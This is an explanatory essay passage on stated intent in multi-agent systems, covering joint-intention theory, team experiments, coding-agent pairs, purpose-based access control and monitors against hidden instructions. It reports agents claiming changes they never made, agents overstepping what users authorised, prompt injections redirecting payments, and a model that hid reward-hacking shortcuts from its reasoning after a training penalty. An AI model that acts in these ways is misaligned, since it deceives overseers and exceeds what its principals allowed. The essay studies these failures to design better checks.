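Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal gives each member an individual persistent goal. They also prove that a member who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible becomes committed to making this mutually believed. The duty to inform therefore follows from the definition of a joint persistent goal. If the purchasing and scheduling agents had a joint persistent goal of running line 3 on Saturday, the purchasing agent would have to tell the scheduling agent about the cancelled delivery.

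The 1990 weak goal doesn't cover the case where the planner calls off the Saturday run and tells only the purchasing agent. Tambe's version in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* does, because it requires a member to report when the goal has become irrelevant.

The duty also benefits the agent waiting for news, which can keep working through a long silence because its partner would have told it if the work had become pointless. If both agents stopped at the first doubt, the project would collapse. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

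The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is difficult in practice. The purchasing agent can't be sure that its message arrived, and the scheduling agent can't be sure that its acknowledgement did either. Software usually has to use a weaker method, such as resending a message until an answer comes. The agents also have no joint persistent goal if either doubts the other's commitment, or even believes that the other doubts its own.

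### Shared plans

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed a rival theory, SharedPlans, in which teamwork doesn't depend on a joint commitment of the group. Their 1996 version relies on an attitude called "intending that", which an agent can have towards something other agents will do. According to Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan for an activity if:

- all the members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group carry it out;
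- they mutually believe in the same recipe, or list of steps;
- for each step, some member or subgroup has a full plan of its own;
- the other members believe that this member or subgroup knows a way to do the step, and intend that it succeed.

A team member doesn't need to know the details of another member's steps. The scheduling agent has to believe that the purchasing agent can get the bearings, but it doesn't need to know which supplier the purchasing agent has chosen. Most teams have only a partial SharedPlan, in which they haven't yet settled some of the steps or who will do them.

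Both theories lead the purchasing agent to report the cancelled delivery, but for different reasons. Under a joint intention, it must tell its teammates that the goal can no longer be achieved. Under a SharedPlan, it intends that the Saturday shift go well, works out that the scheduling agent can't plan the shift properly without this news, and so passes it on. This takes more reasoning, but it can also lead an agent to share information that the duty to inform doesn't cover. For example, the purchasing agent might mention that the bearings will arrive on two pallets, because the scheduling agent has to find space for them.

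### Three teams on an electricity network

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes working software built with joint intentions and reports their measured effect. The test simulated fault diagnosis in an electricity network and was based on a real application in northern Spain. One agent monitored the network, another pinpointed the faulty equipment, and a third worked out which area had lost power. In Jennings's earlier system, agents had kept pursuing goals that another agent knew were obsolete, or had waited for the results of tasks that another agent had abandoned.

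The new agents followed a model called joint responsibility, in which agents commit to an agreed plan as well as a joint goal, since agents with the same goal might otherwise choose methods that undo each other's work. Jennings's *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* lists seven conditions that end an agent's commitment. Three concern the goal, such as when the reason for it no longer holds, and four concern the plan, such as when nobody can carry out one of its steps. An agent that drops its commitment must inform the others.

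The agent that detects the need for a team asks the others whether they will take part. It then proposes a time for each step, and the agent responsible for that step accepts the time or suggests another. The agents store the resulting joint intention, with its purpose, participants, steps and timings, and check later events against it. This record is an intent component by the definitions used here.

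Jennings compared three groups of agents:

- Responsible agents followed the whole model.
- Implicit agents had only individual intentions. Each had a list of the results that the others could use, and sent them those results.
- Selfish agents formed joint intentions just as the responsible ones did, but an agent that detected a problem stopped work without telling the others.

Jennings measured wasted effort, the time from when a problem arose until an agent stopped working on the joint task. If the fault turned out at time 10 to have been temporary and an agent continued its diagnosis until time 15, it wasted 5 units. The whole task took 68 units when nothing went wrong. The table shows how the other two groups did in comparison with the responsible agents:

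| Problem | Agent that detects it | Implicit agents | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was only temporary | Monitoring agent | The same | Worse |
| Too much data is missing for a diagnosis | Diagnosis agent | Worse | Worse |
| The network has changed so much that the diagnosis is out of date | Monitoring agent | The same | Worse |
| The monitoring agent's data feed breaks | Monitoring agent | Worse | Worse |

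The implicit agents did well when the bad news was a result that others used, such as a report that the network was back to normal. But an agent that gave up had no result to send. When the diagnosis agent stopped for lack of data, for example, the monitoring agent would have kept monitoring forever, so Jennings added a time limit of 80 units.

In another test, Jennings interrupted the agents with short, unrelated tasks. The responsible agents announced their delays, which let the others do something else in the meantime. The implicit agents sat idle and took longer to finish. The difference would have been smaller in the original scenario, because Jennings had made the steps depend more closely on each other for this test.

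Jennings then varied the chance of a problem from 0 to 100% and averaged the results over 100 runs. The responsible agents wasted much less effort than the other two groups, and their advantage grew as problems became more likely. The selfish agents wasted the most.

Forming a team took time, however. When messages took 1 unit to arrive, the responsible agents started work at time 19. The implicit monitoring agent started at time 7, and the other implicit agents followed as soon as they received its message. When messages took 15 units, the responsible agents didn't start until time 131, while the implicit monitoring agent still started at time 7. Each extra unit of message delay therefore held up the responsible agents by about 8 units. The extra computing was slight unless Jennings severely restricted the agents' processing power. Jennings suggests that designers could help teams start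 sooner by settling some arrangements in advance.

Storing a joint intention was of little use unless the agents also told each other when it failed. The selfish agents stored the same joint intention as the responsible agents and lacked only the rule to inform, yet they did worse than agents with no joint intention. They came last partly because Jennings also stopped them from volunteering useful results, something the implicit agents still did.

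The stored intention is still useful because it identifies whom to inform and about what. A designer could instead write a separate rule for each case. Jennings's earlier system had a rule that an agent should report back after finishing a task for another agent, but only because the designer had thought of it. A fourth group with individual intentions and a full set of such rules would have shown how much the joint intention adds.

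### Helicopter teams

Tambe ran into the limits of separate rules while building software pilots for a military training simulator. In one type of mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flies to a holding point, where most of them wait while one or two scouts inspect the position ahead. Tambe and colleagues at first wrote a coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. As the missions became more complex, the pilots failed in ways that nobody had foreseen:

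- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company behind.
- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- A company's orders didn't assign anyone to scout, so it also waited indefinitely.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, and the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

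In 1997, Tambe described STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork that replaced these plans. Each pilot's plans distinguish team activities from individual ones. Before starting a team activity, the pilots confirm to each other that they are committed to it. Since team activities contain smaller ones, the pilots build a hierarchy of joint intentions, which resembles a partial SharedPlan.

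The duty to inform would have kept the commander from leaving without telling anyone, but it can't help when the scout crashes and can't report. STEAM handles this case by representing how the activity depends on its members. Scouting ahead, for example, requires both a scout and a company that waits for its report. Once the others detect that their only scout is gone, they can infer that the activity is impossible and fly home. If the orders didn't assign a scout, another subteam can take over the role. A time limit would also have ended the wait, but it wouldn't have indicated whether the company should go home or appoint a scout.

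According to Tambe, STEAM dealt with all nine failures he lists from the earlier version. Its pilots took part in about 10 military exercises, where expert human pilots judged them favourably. But Tambe gives no failure rate for the earlier version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The evidence that STEAM's rules can be reused is better. In the attack missions, 283 of each pilot's 1,575 rules came from STEAM. All 283 worked unchanged for teams of up to 16 pilots escorting and flying transport helicopters. Only 38% carried over to simulated football, mainly because the players often couldn't recognise what their own teammates were doing. Tambe estimates that reproducing just the basic messages for the attack missions by hand would take 51 rules, three for each of 17 team activities, and more than a hundred if the pilots also had to judge when a message was worth sending.

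STEAM pilots do make that judgement, by weighing the penalty for sending a message against the harm that could result if the team lost coordination. Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. All three teams had the same joint intentions. Each had four pilots and flew the attack mission under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or a high penalty for radio messages.

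The balanced and cautious teams completed every mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced one. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, this was because it got stuck on the way to the battle position. In a transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but it went wrong when Tambe made the transport helicopters late.

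Applying the duty to inform literally can require too much communication in a large team. The purchasing agent should report that no bearings will arrive by Friday, but it doesn't need to announce every reminder it sends to a supplier.

### Pairs of coding agents

Language-model agents can write to each other in ordinary language, which might seem to make formal joint intentions unnecessary. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well pairs of agents coordinate this way. It has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that are compatible but usually affect the same code.

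Each agent received a description of one feature and worked on its own copy of the code, where it couldn't see the other's changes. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, and counted the task as a success only if the result passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features by itself. The success rates were:

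| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents without messages | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Across the five models, pairs of agents completed 558 tasks, while single agents completed 1,039. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

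Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps but made no significant difference to success. They did help most of the models avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. This advantage disappeared with more tolerant merging, which resolved many of the clashes anyway. The agents found it harder to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values to use.

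Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down:

- In 42% the cause was expectation. One agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if it weren't happening.
- In 32% the cause was commitment. For example, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.
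- In 26% the cause was communication. One agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

These percentages are rough, because there were only 50 runs and the causes depend on the researchers' interpretation. But they suggest that a duty to inform would solve only part of the problem. The prompt already told each agent to summarise its work in a final message, and an agent could send one that reported a change it hadn't made.

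In Levesque and colleagues' theory, meeting a joint commitment includes establishing mutual belief that the goal has been achieved. They think this is why contracts usually specify concrete deliverables. Khatua and colleagues similarly recommend commitments that a partner can check. For example, an agent might paste in the exact form of a function it has written, or test the combined code before reporting that it is finished.

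They did not test these measures. A shared record of promises could plausibly reduce the failures of commitment, provided a program checked each promise against the code. It would probably do less for the failures of expectation, because those agents had already received the information and not acted on it. A controller might have to test each agent's work against what its partner had announced.

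A few successful pairs worked out something close to a joint intention for themselves, although this was rare. They proposed how to divide the work, confirmed the division explicitly or named the lines that each would edit. Pairs that began with a message about their plans had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. More capable pairs may be more likely to start with a plan, so this doesn't prove that planning early prevents conflicts.

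The models date from 2025, so the scores are a weak guide to how well agents coordinate in late 2026. The comparison with a single agent also favours working alone, because Khatua and colleagues chose features that overlap, and a single agent has nothing to merge. The comparison doesn't show how well agents would do on tasks that don't overlap, or how much time a pair might save.

### Doing without a joint intention

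If one agent can do the whole job, a company can avoid the problem by not forming a team. That isn't always possible, for example when the purchasing agent is allowed to spend money and the scheduling agent isn't.

The next simplest arrangement is a central coordinator that assigns the work, receives news of every change and forwards it to the agents affected. If each of 16 agents had one change to report and told all the others directly, they would send 240 messages. With a coordinator, they would send 16, plus whatever the coordinator forwards.

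A team with a coordinator still needs a joint plan, although the plan is now held in one place. The members still have to report their problems, and the coordinator needs a record of who depends on whom. The coordinator may also lack information that only the members have. In Jennings's teams, for example, the organiser couldn't dictate the timetable because it had no information about the other agents' existing commitments. Khatua and colleagues note that teams of language-model agents often fail even when their software includes an explicit coordinator.

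Agents could also infer their partners' intentions by watching them. This saves messages, but the convoy shows how easily an observer can misread a turn or a stop. STEAM limits the risk by having pilots infer only whether a teammate still intends to do its part, without reconstructing its whole plan. This approach also requires an agent to see what its partner is doing, which the agents in CooperBench could not do.

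The Saturday shift could instead use a fixed interface, with the order system notifying the scheduling agent whenever an order changes, as ordinary business software often does. Jennings's implicit agents worked in much the same way, and they started faster than the responsible ones. Jennings accepts that the overhead of joint responsibility may be too high where joint work rarely has problems.

A notice that an order has been cancelled would have spared the crew a wasted Saturday. But the scheduling agent would have received the same notice on Tuesday, when the Wednesday supplier had its fire and the purchasing agent then ordered from the Friday supplier, and it might have cancelled the shift unnecessarily. To tell the two cases apart, the scheduling agent has to know whether the purchasing agent still intends to have the bearings by Friday. One extra field in the order system could hold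 that information, as long as the purchasing agent updates it when it gives up.

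## How actions are checked against an agent's stated purpose

Suppose the purchasing agent may place orders of up to 12,000 euros with any vetted supplier, and it orders 500 bearings that fit no machine in the factory. The payment software lets the order through because the supplier is vetted and the price is 9,000 euros. The agent had permission to place the order, but the order serves no company purpose. To stop the order, the system has to compare it with a statement of what the agent is for, or of what the planner asked the agent to buy.

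### Permission and purpose

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines a permission as allowing one specific operation, such as reading a document. It defines a grant as passing part of a user's authority to an agent for one task, under stated conditions. One permission doesn't imply another, so an agent allowed to read a supplier's contract isn't necessarily allowed to send it to anyone.

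*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also describes the gap that Bucci and Lu noted in access credentials, using the example of OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software access to an account. An OAuth permission such as "files.read" lets an agent read files but doesn't record which task the agent needs them for, who may receive their contents or when the task ends.

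*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds a check on whether an action is relevant to the declared task. The task record Ψ contains an objective, the resources and types of action the task allows, and any resources it rules out. If S stands for the agent's existing permissions, R for resources and A for types of action, then:

$$
R_\Psi \subseteq R_S \ \text{ and }\ A_\Psi \subseteq A_S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{every action that passes } \Psi \text{ also passes } S
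$$

The software checks the two conditions on the left when it creates the record, so a statement of intent can only narrow what an agent may do. A mistake in the record might block a legitimate order, but it can't authorise one that the agent's permissions forbid. But the check works by matching patterns, so if the record allows orders from the bearing supplier, an order for the wrong bearings will pass.

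A company could instead narrow the agent's permission to fit the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system in which the servers that receive an agent's requests check each value against the user's description of the task. If the planner asks for 500 bearings from the cheapest approved supplier, the order must name the approved supplier with the lowest quote. In tests on simulated tasks, PAUTH accepted every legitimate task and rejected every hostile request. It would probably have more trouble with "keep line 3 supplied", which doesn't imply a particular supplier or quantity. PAUTH also depends on the task description, which is an intent component for that task.

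### A profile of what an agent is for

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, tested a more general approach at Microsoft. They start from three sources of trusted intent:

- Organisational intent (O) covers the company's policies, legal duties and security rules.
- Role intent (R) covers the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does.
- Developer intent (D) covers the purpose built into the agent's instructions, tools and expected ways of working.

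If the sources conflict, organisational intent comes first and developer intent last:

$$
O \succ R \succ D
$$

A lower source can fill a gap that a higher one leaves, but it can't authorise anything the higher one prohibits. If the developer tells the agent to buy from the cheapest supplier and the company requires vetted suppliers, the agent should buy from the cheapest vetted one.

Copty and colleagues treat the user's request as something to check rather than as one of the trusted sources, because it may be mistaken, outside the agent's job or hostile. The stored intent describes the agent's standing job, so it does not include the planner's order for 500 bearings.

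A language model turns the three sources into an "intent profile" with five parts. For the purchasing agent, it might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and criteria for success | Keep production supplied with parts at reasonable cost |
| Function | Tasks and workflows the agent may carry out | Request quotes, place orders, chase deliveries |
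| Tools | Which tools it may use, and under what conditions | Payments of up to 12,000 euros per order |
| Data | Which data it may use, and for what | May read production schedules but not show them to suppliers |
| Boundary | What it must refuse or pass to a person | No unvetted suppliers |

Copty and colleagues then define what it means for an agent to preserve intent. A run τ starts with a user's request u and a context h₀, and continues with the agent's actions a₁ to a_T. The function C is 1 if an action, in its context, is consistent with the profile P, and 0 if it isn't:

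$$
\tau = (u, h_0, a_1, \dots, a_T), \qquad \text{Preserve}(\tau, P) \iff C(a_t, h_t, P) = 1 \ \text{ for every } t
$$

A single action inconsistent with the agent's stated purpose counts as "intent drift". Unlike goal drift under ordinary pressure, it is often caused by an attacker. An attempted attack leads to drift only if the agent acts on it. For example, if a supplier's quote contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account, the agent preserves intent as long as it ignores the text.

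The definition leaves the difficult part to C. Whether an order for 500 useless bearings is consistent with "keep production supplied" depends on which machines the factory has, and the formula provides no way to find out. Copty and colleagues accept that nobody can judge consistency perfectly and use language models to approximate it. Like Kaelbling and Rosenschein's test, the definition also seems to let an agent pass by doing nothing, since one that keeps waiting for better quotes may never break a constraint.

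### Sorting 887 requests

In their first experiment, Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps a language model judge requests before an agent acts on them. The model had to sort each request into one of four classes:

- Benign requests fit the agent's job, such as a request for bearing quotes.
- Out-of-scope requests are innocent but don't fit, as when the planner asks the purchasing agent to plan her holiday.
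- Abusive requests deliberately misuse the agent without attacking it. An employee might use the purchasing agent as a free tutor for an evening course.
- Malicious requests have an explicit aim such as stealing data or getting round a security control.

A fixed computer procedure first chose the agent, action and correct label for each test sample, and GPT-5.4 then wrote the policies and conversation to match. Another model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected samples that didn't fit their labels, which left 887 of the 1,000 samples, covering 35 agents. People who checked 100 of these found 98 correctly labelled.

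The classifier was DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every condition. Its input was the conversation alone, the conversation with the raw policies and agent configuration, or the conversation with the profile.

Copty and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the out-of-scope class, precision is the share of requests given that label that really belong there, and recall is the share of all out-of-scope requests that the classifier finds. With precision p and recall r, the score is:

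$$
F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}
$$

F1 is low if either number is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the four classes, so each class counts equally however many samples it has. The results were:

| What the classifier saw | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out-of-scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| With raw policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
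| With the profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The profile raised macro-F1 by 34 points over the raw text. To see how much this gain depended on the choice of agents, Copty and colleagues repeatedly redrew the 35 agents at random and recalculated it. The gain was between 29.5 and 39.0 points in 95% of these draws.

Most of the improvement came from innocent requests outside the agent's job. With the raw text, the classifier labelled many of these as benign. The profile also helped it separate attacks from mere misuse, although recall on abusive requests fell by 16 points. The F1 score for that class still rose because the classifier put far fewer other requests in it.

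### Structure or extra interpretation

This comparison helps show whether explicitness matters because both classifiers' inputs came from the same source material. The raw text scattered the agent's purpose and limits across policies, a role description and the configuration, while the profile put them in one place under fixed headings. If having the information somewhere in the context window were enough, the two classifiers should have scored about the same.

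But the profile also contained the results of another model's work. MAI-Thinking-1 had already resolved the conflicts between the policies and worked out what they implied for this agent. The classifier given the raw text had to do this for every request, as well as choose a label.

On Kirsh's view of explicitness, that is no objection, because a designer makes information explicit by doing the work beforehand. But the extracting model may also have added something. Copty and colleagues note that many agents' instructions describe a function without stating its limits. If the instructions describe a purchasing assistant and never mention travel, the model might write "no travel bookings" in the boundary section. The company may well want that rule, but it is a new decision rather than a clearer statement of an old one.

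The classifier may also have scored very low on out-of-scope requests with the raw text simply because it treated anything not prohibited as acceptable. A capable model given a purchasing agent's instructions should be able to identify planning a holiday as outside the job. Telling the classifier to work out the agent's limits first might have closed part of the gap. Copty and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test an ordinary prose summary of the policies by MAI-Thinking-1, which would have been a useful control for separating the effect of the five headings from that of the extra reading.

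MAI-Thinking-1 both wrote the profiles and decided which samples to keep. It removed requests whose labels it disagreed with, which may have favoured a classifier that read its profiles. It rejected only about a tenth of the samples, so this effect probably accounts for a small part of the 34 points.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for interpreting an agent's policies once, in advance, and storing the result, but weaker evidence for this particular structure. The experiment also used short synthetic summaries as policies. A real company's rules are spread over many documents, which would make a profile more useful but harder to extract correctly.

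### Checking what agents did

The second experiment used runs in which agents had already acted. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Copty and colleagues ran its four agents, which handle office work, travel, banking and messaging, on GPT-4o without any defences, producing 10,536 usable runs. An attack succeeded in 2,480 runs and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 had no attack. AgentDojo determines success by inspecting the simulated accounts and files, so no language model had to judge the outcome.

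Four monitors, also running on GPT-4o, then scored each run for signs of a successful attack. One was given only the run, another the run and the agent's raw configuration, and a third the run and the profile. The fourth was AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's request.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve. If someone picks one run with a successful attack and one other run at random, this is the chance that the monitor gives the first a higher score. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Copty and colleagues also reported what happened when each monitor raised an alarm at a score of 0.5 or more:

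| Monitor | Area under the curve | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| With raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| With the profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, with the user's request | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |

The profile monitor was best at ranking runs but much less precise than AlignmentCheck at the fixed threshold. Going by these rates, it caught about 50 more successful attacks than AlignmentCheck and raised about 640 more false alarms. A different threshold might well fix this, since the profile monitor did better than the others at most settings, particularly those with few false alarms. But a company would need labelled examples of its own agents' behaviour to choose that threshold.

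Most of these false alarms must have come from runs where an attack failed, because only 97 runs had no attack. A security team might want to know about failed attacks too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt an honest order for bearings.

The profile's advantage of about 5 points over the raw configuration is also hard to attribute entirely to purpose. In this experiment, the profile included rules about which tool outputs to trust and where the values in a request should come from. These rules help against hidden instructions whatever the agent's purpose is.

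GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models can differ greatly in how easily such attacks redirect them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from an outside company's test in July 2026. With no checks on their actions, Anthropic's latest models followed hidden instructions in 0.09% of attempts on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 19%. A monitor tuned on GPT-4o's failures may therefore have few failures to catch in one current agent and many in another.

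### The price in refused work

Copty and colleagues also used the profile to prevent bad outcomes in a simulation based on the 887 requests. One method, input alignment, rewrites or blocks material before it reaches the agent. Success meant fully carrying out a benign request or completely refusing a request from any other class.

| Method | Average | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious |
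|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69% | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter, which uses the agent's original instructions | 78% | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Alignment with the profile | 85% | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

With the protection, success on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%. The average understates how much this could matter, because it weights each class equally and most requests in a company are presumably legitimate. If 98% were legitimate and the rest were split evenly between the other classes, the unprotected agent would handle about 96% of requests correctly and the protected one about 91%. The protection could still be worthwhile, since one successful theft may cost more than dozens of refused orders.

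Writing the profile into the agent's own instructions helped less. It raised the average to 83%, only slightly above the 80% and 81% reached by two methods that only changed how the prompt separated instructions from other text, without adding any information about purpose. It also lowered success on benign requests to 94%, while the other two methods kept it at 97%.

Extracting a profile requires a large model, but it only needs to be done when the agent or its policies change. The check runs on every interaction. Copty and colleagues expect that a smaller, faster model can do this check, though they haven't tested one.

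### Checking against the user's request

AlignmentCheck's precision suggests that the user's request is a good reference when the user is honest, as AgentDojo assumes. The request and the profile catch different mistakes, even if the monitor's judgement is perfect:

| What happens | Compared with the request | Compared with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a quote redirects a payment | Flagged | Flagged |
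| The agent orders 600 bearings instead of 500 to get a discount | Flagged | Probably passed |
| An employee asks the agent to buy a television for his home | Passed | Flagged |

A monitor could catch the factory's order for useless bearings by comparing it with the planner's request if she asked for the right diameter and the agent got it wrong. If she typed the wrong diameter, the order matches her request exactly, and the monitor would need the list of machines to notice the mistake.

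Companies already check agents' actions against the user's request. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and blocks those that don't serve the user's stated goal. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Parker doesn't report the model's error rates.

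Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether riskier actions by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, may go ahead. A fast filter looks at each one, and a slower step with reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised.

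In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, which wasn't consent to overwrite the project's history. A monitor has the same problem when a planner writes "sort out the bearings", because storing her exact words won't settle whether they authorise an 11,700-euro order.

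Anthropic also tried a version that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Here the stated intent was useful mainly for letting legitimate work through, so a company that can tolerate more interruptions could do without it.

The check is harder when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything the second agent does to follow it looks authorised. Claude Code therefore also checks the instruction at the handover, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

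An organisation could instead have a clerk approve each action. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk spending the company's money. But Claude Code's users also accept 97% of approval prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. A planner might do better to review the agent's plan for the week than to approve every order.

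### Why the agent's own account is a poor reference

A monitor could instead ask the agent what each action is for. The agent's reasoning seems the natural place to look for a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person or organisation chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. Many language models write out some of their planning before they act, so an auditor could read it to check what an action was for.

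Google's experience shows how this can fail. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, without doing the work properly. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

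- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is the rise in shortcuts themselves, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model disclosed about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't disclose rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and thought it was improving.

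In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The danger comes from training that rewards an agent for reasoning that looks good, not from merely reading the reasoning. A company could do this by accident if it trained its purchasing agent on runs that a monitor had approved. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported that written reasoning can be incomplete even without such an accident.

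An honest agent's account can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from a session before its classifier sees it, because the agent might argue persuasively that the user had already approved an action. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could see these messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic still considers it useful to monitor an agent's reasoning alongside its actions, since this can expose a bad plan whose individual actions look harmless.

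This affects who should write the entries in an intent component. In Markaj and colleagues' shared register, agents state their own intentions, which is reasonable when the aim is to find clashes between plans. When the record is used to check the bearing order, the agent can enter the supplier it has chosen, but the planner or the company should set the quantity, the ceiling and the purpose. If the agent could rewrite those fields, it could change the record to match an order for 600 bearings.

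## How a stated intent goes wrong and how it is revised

A goal can be wrong even if the agent can't rewrite it. The planner may have left something out, or the factory may have changed since she wrote the goal. A monitor that checks every order against a faulty record will approve wrong orders and may block right ones.

### Faults in the record

Suppose the purchasing agent has a standing goal of buying 500 bearings a month for line 3, and the company closes the line in March. If nobody updates the record, the agent orders another 500 in April. The supplier is vetted and the price is under the ceiling, so the order passes every check. The company will probably first notice the problem when bearings pile up in the warehouse.

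*The agent unconscious*, an article from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a similar case without giving a source. An agent kept sending procurement requests to two directors who had left the company. The requests sat unread for weeks, and nobody connected the backlog with the agent because it was following its approval list correctly. The best remedy for an outdated goal is to link it to whatever it depends on, as production planning systems already do for single purchases. Closing line 3 would then suspend the standing goal without anybody having to remember it.

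A record can also be incomplete from the start. The planner may specify the quantity, the date and the ceiling but forget that line 3 is dusty and needs sealed bearings. The agent buys cheaper open ones, and the maintenance crew sends them back. The planner could add "sealed" to the record, but the next omission will probably be something else. Recording what the bearings are for and where they will run helps more, because the agent can then work out some of the missing requirements and ask about others.

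Another fault is to replace the goal with something easier to measure. The company wants parts at reasonable cost, but its software can calculate the price per bearing, so the agent's recorded goal is to minimise that price. A sign of this fault is that the price falls while line 3 stops more often, because the cheapest bearings wear out sooner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a game-playing system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat race. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

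Economists have studied the same problem in pay. Teachers who are paid by test scores may spend less time on skills that the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from this that designers should sometimes weaken or omit the reward for a measurable result. For the bearings, that could mean capping the price at 24 euros each instead of making a low price the goal, so that the agent has no reason to accept a worse bearing to save another 50 cents.

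Finally, a record may have no effect. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) uses the term "inert intent" for commitments that an agent holds but that rarely influence its behaviour, because it doesn't connect them with what it perceives. The problem shows when the planner cuts the order from 500 to 350 and the agent still buys 500, much as some of the trading agents kept pursuing profit after their prompt had changed. A company can test for this by changing one field in a trial run and checking whether the agent's orders change. The most dependable remedy is to have the controller read the field before it releases a payment.

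An unused record can hide the other faults. If a company connects its payment controls to a goals file that no software has used for a year, the controls will start enforcing any mistakes that have built up in it, so somebody should check the file first.

### Why no record is complete

Economists call an agreement that covers every action in every possible situation a complete contingent contract. It would align an agent perfectly with its principal, but people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same obstacles prevent designers from fully specifying a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. The obstacles apply equally well to the planner's request:

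- She can't think of everything, and a fire at the supplier may not occur to her.
- Thinking and drafting take time. She could perhaps list 40 contingencies, but not for an order worth 10,800 euros.
- Some terms are impossible to enforce because nobody can verify them, such as an instruction to stay on good terms with the supplier.
- It may be better to leave the details open until the quotes arrive.

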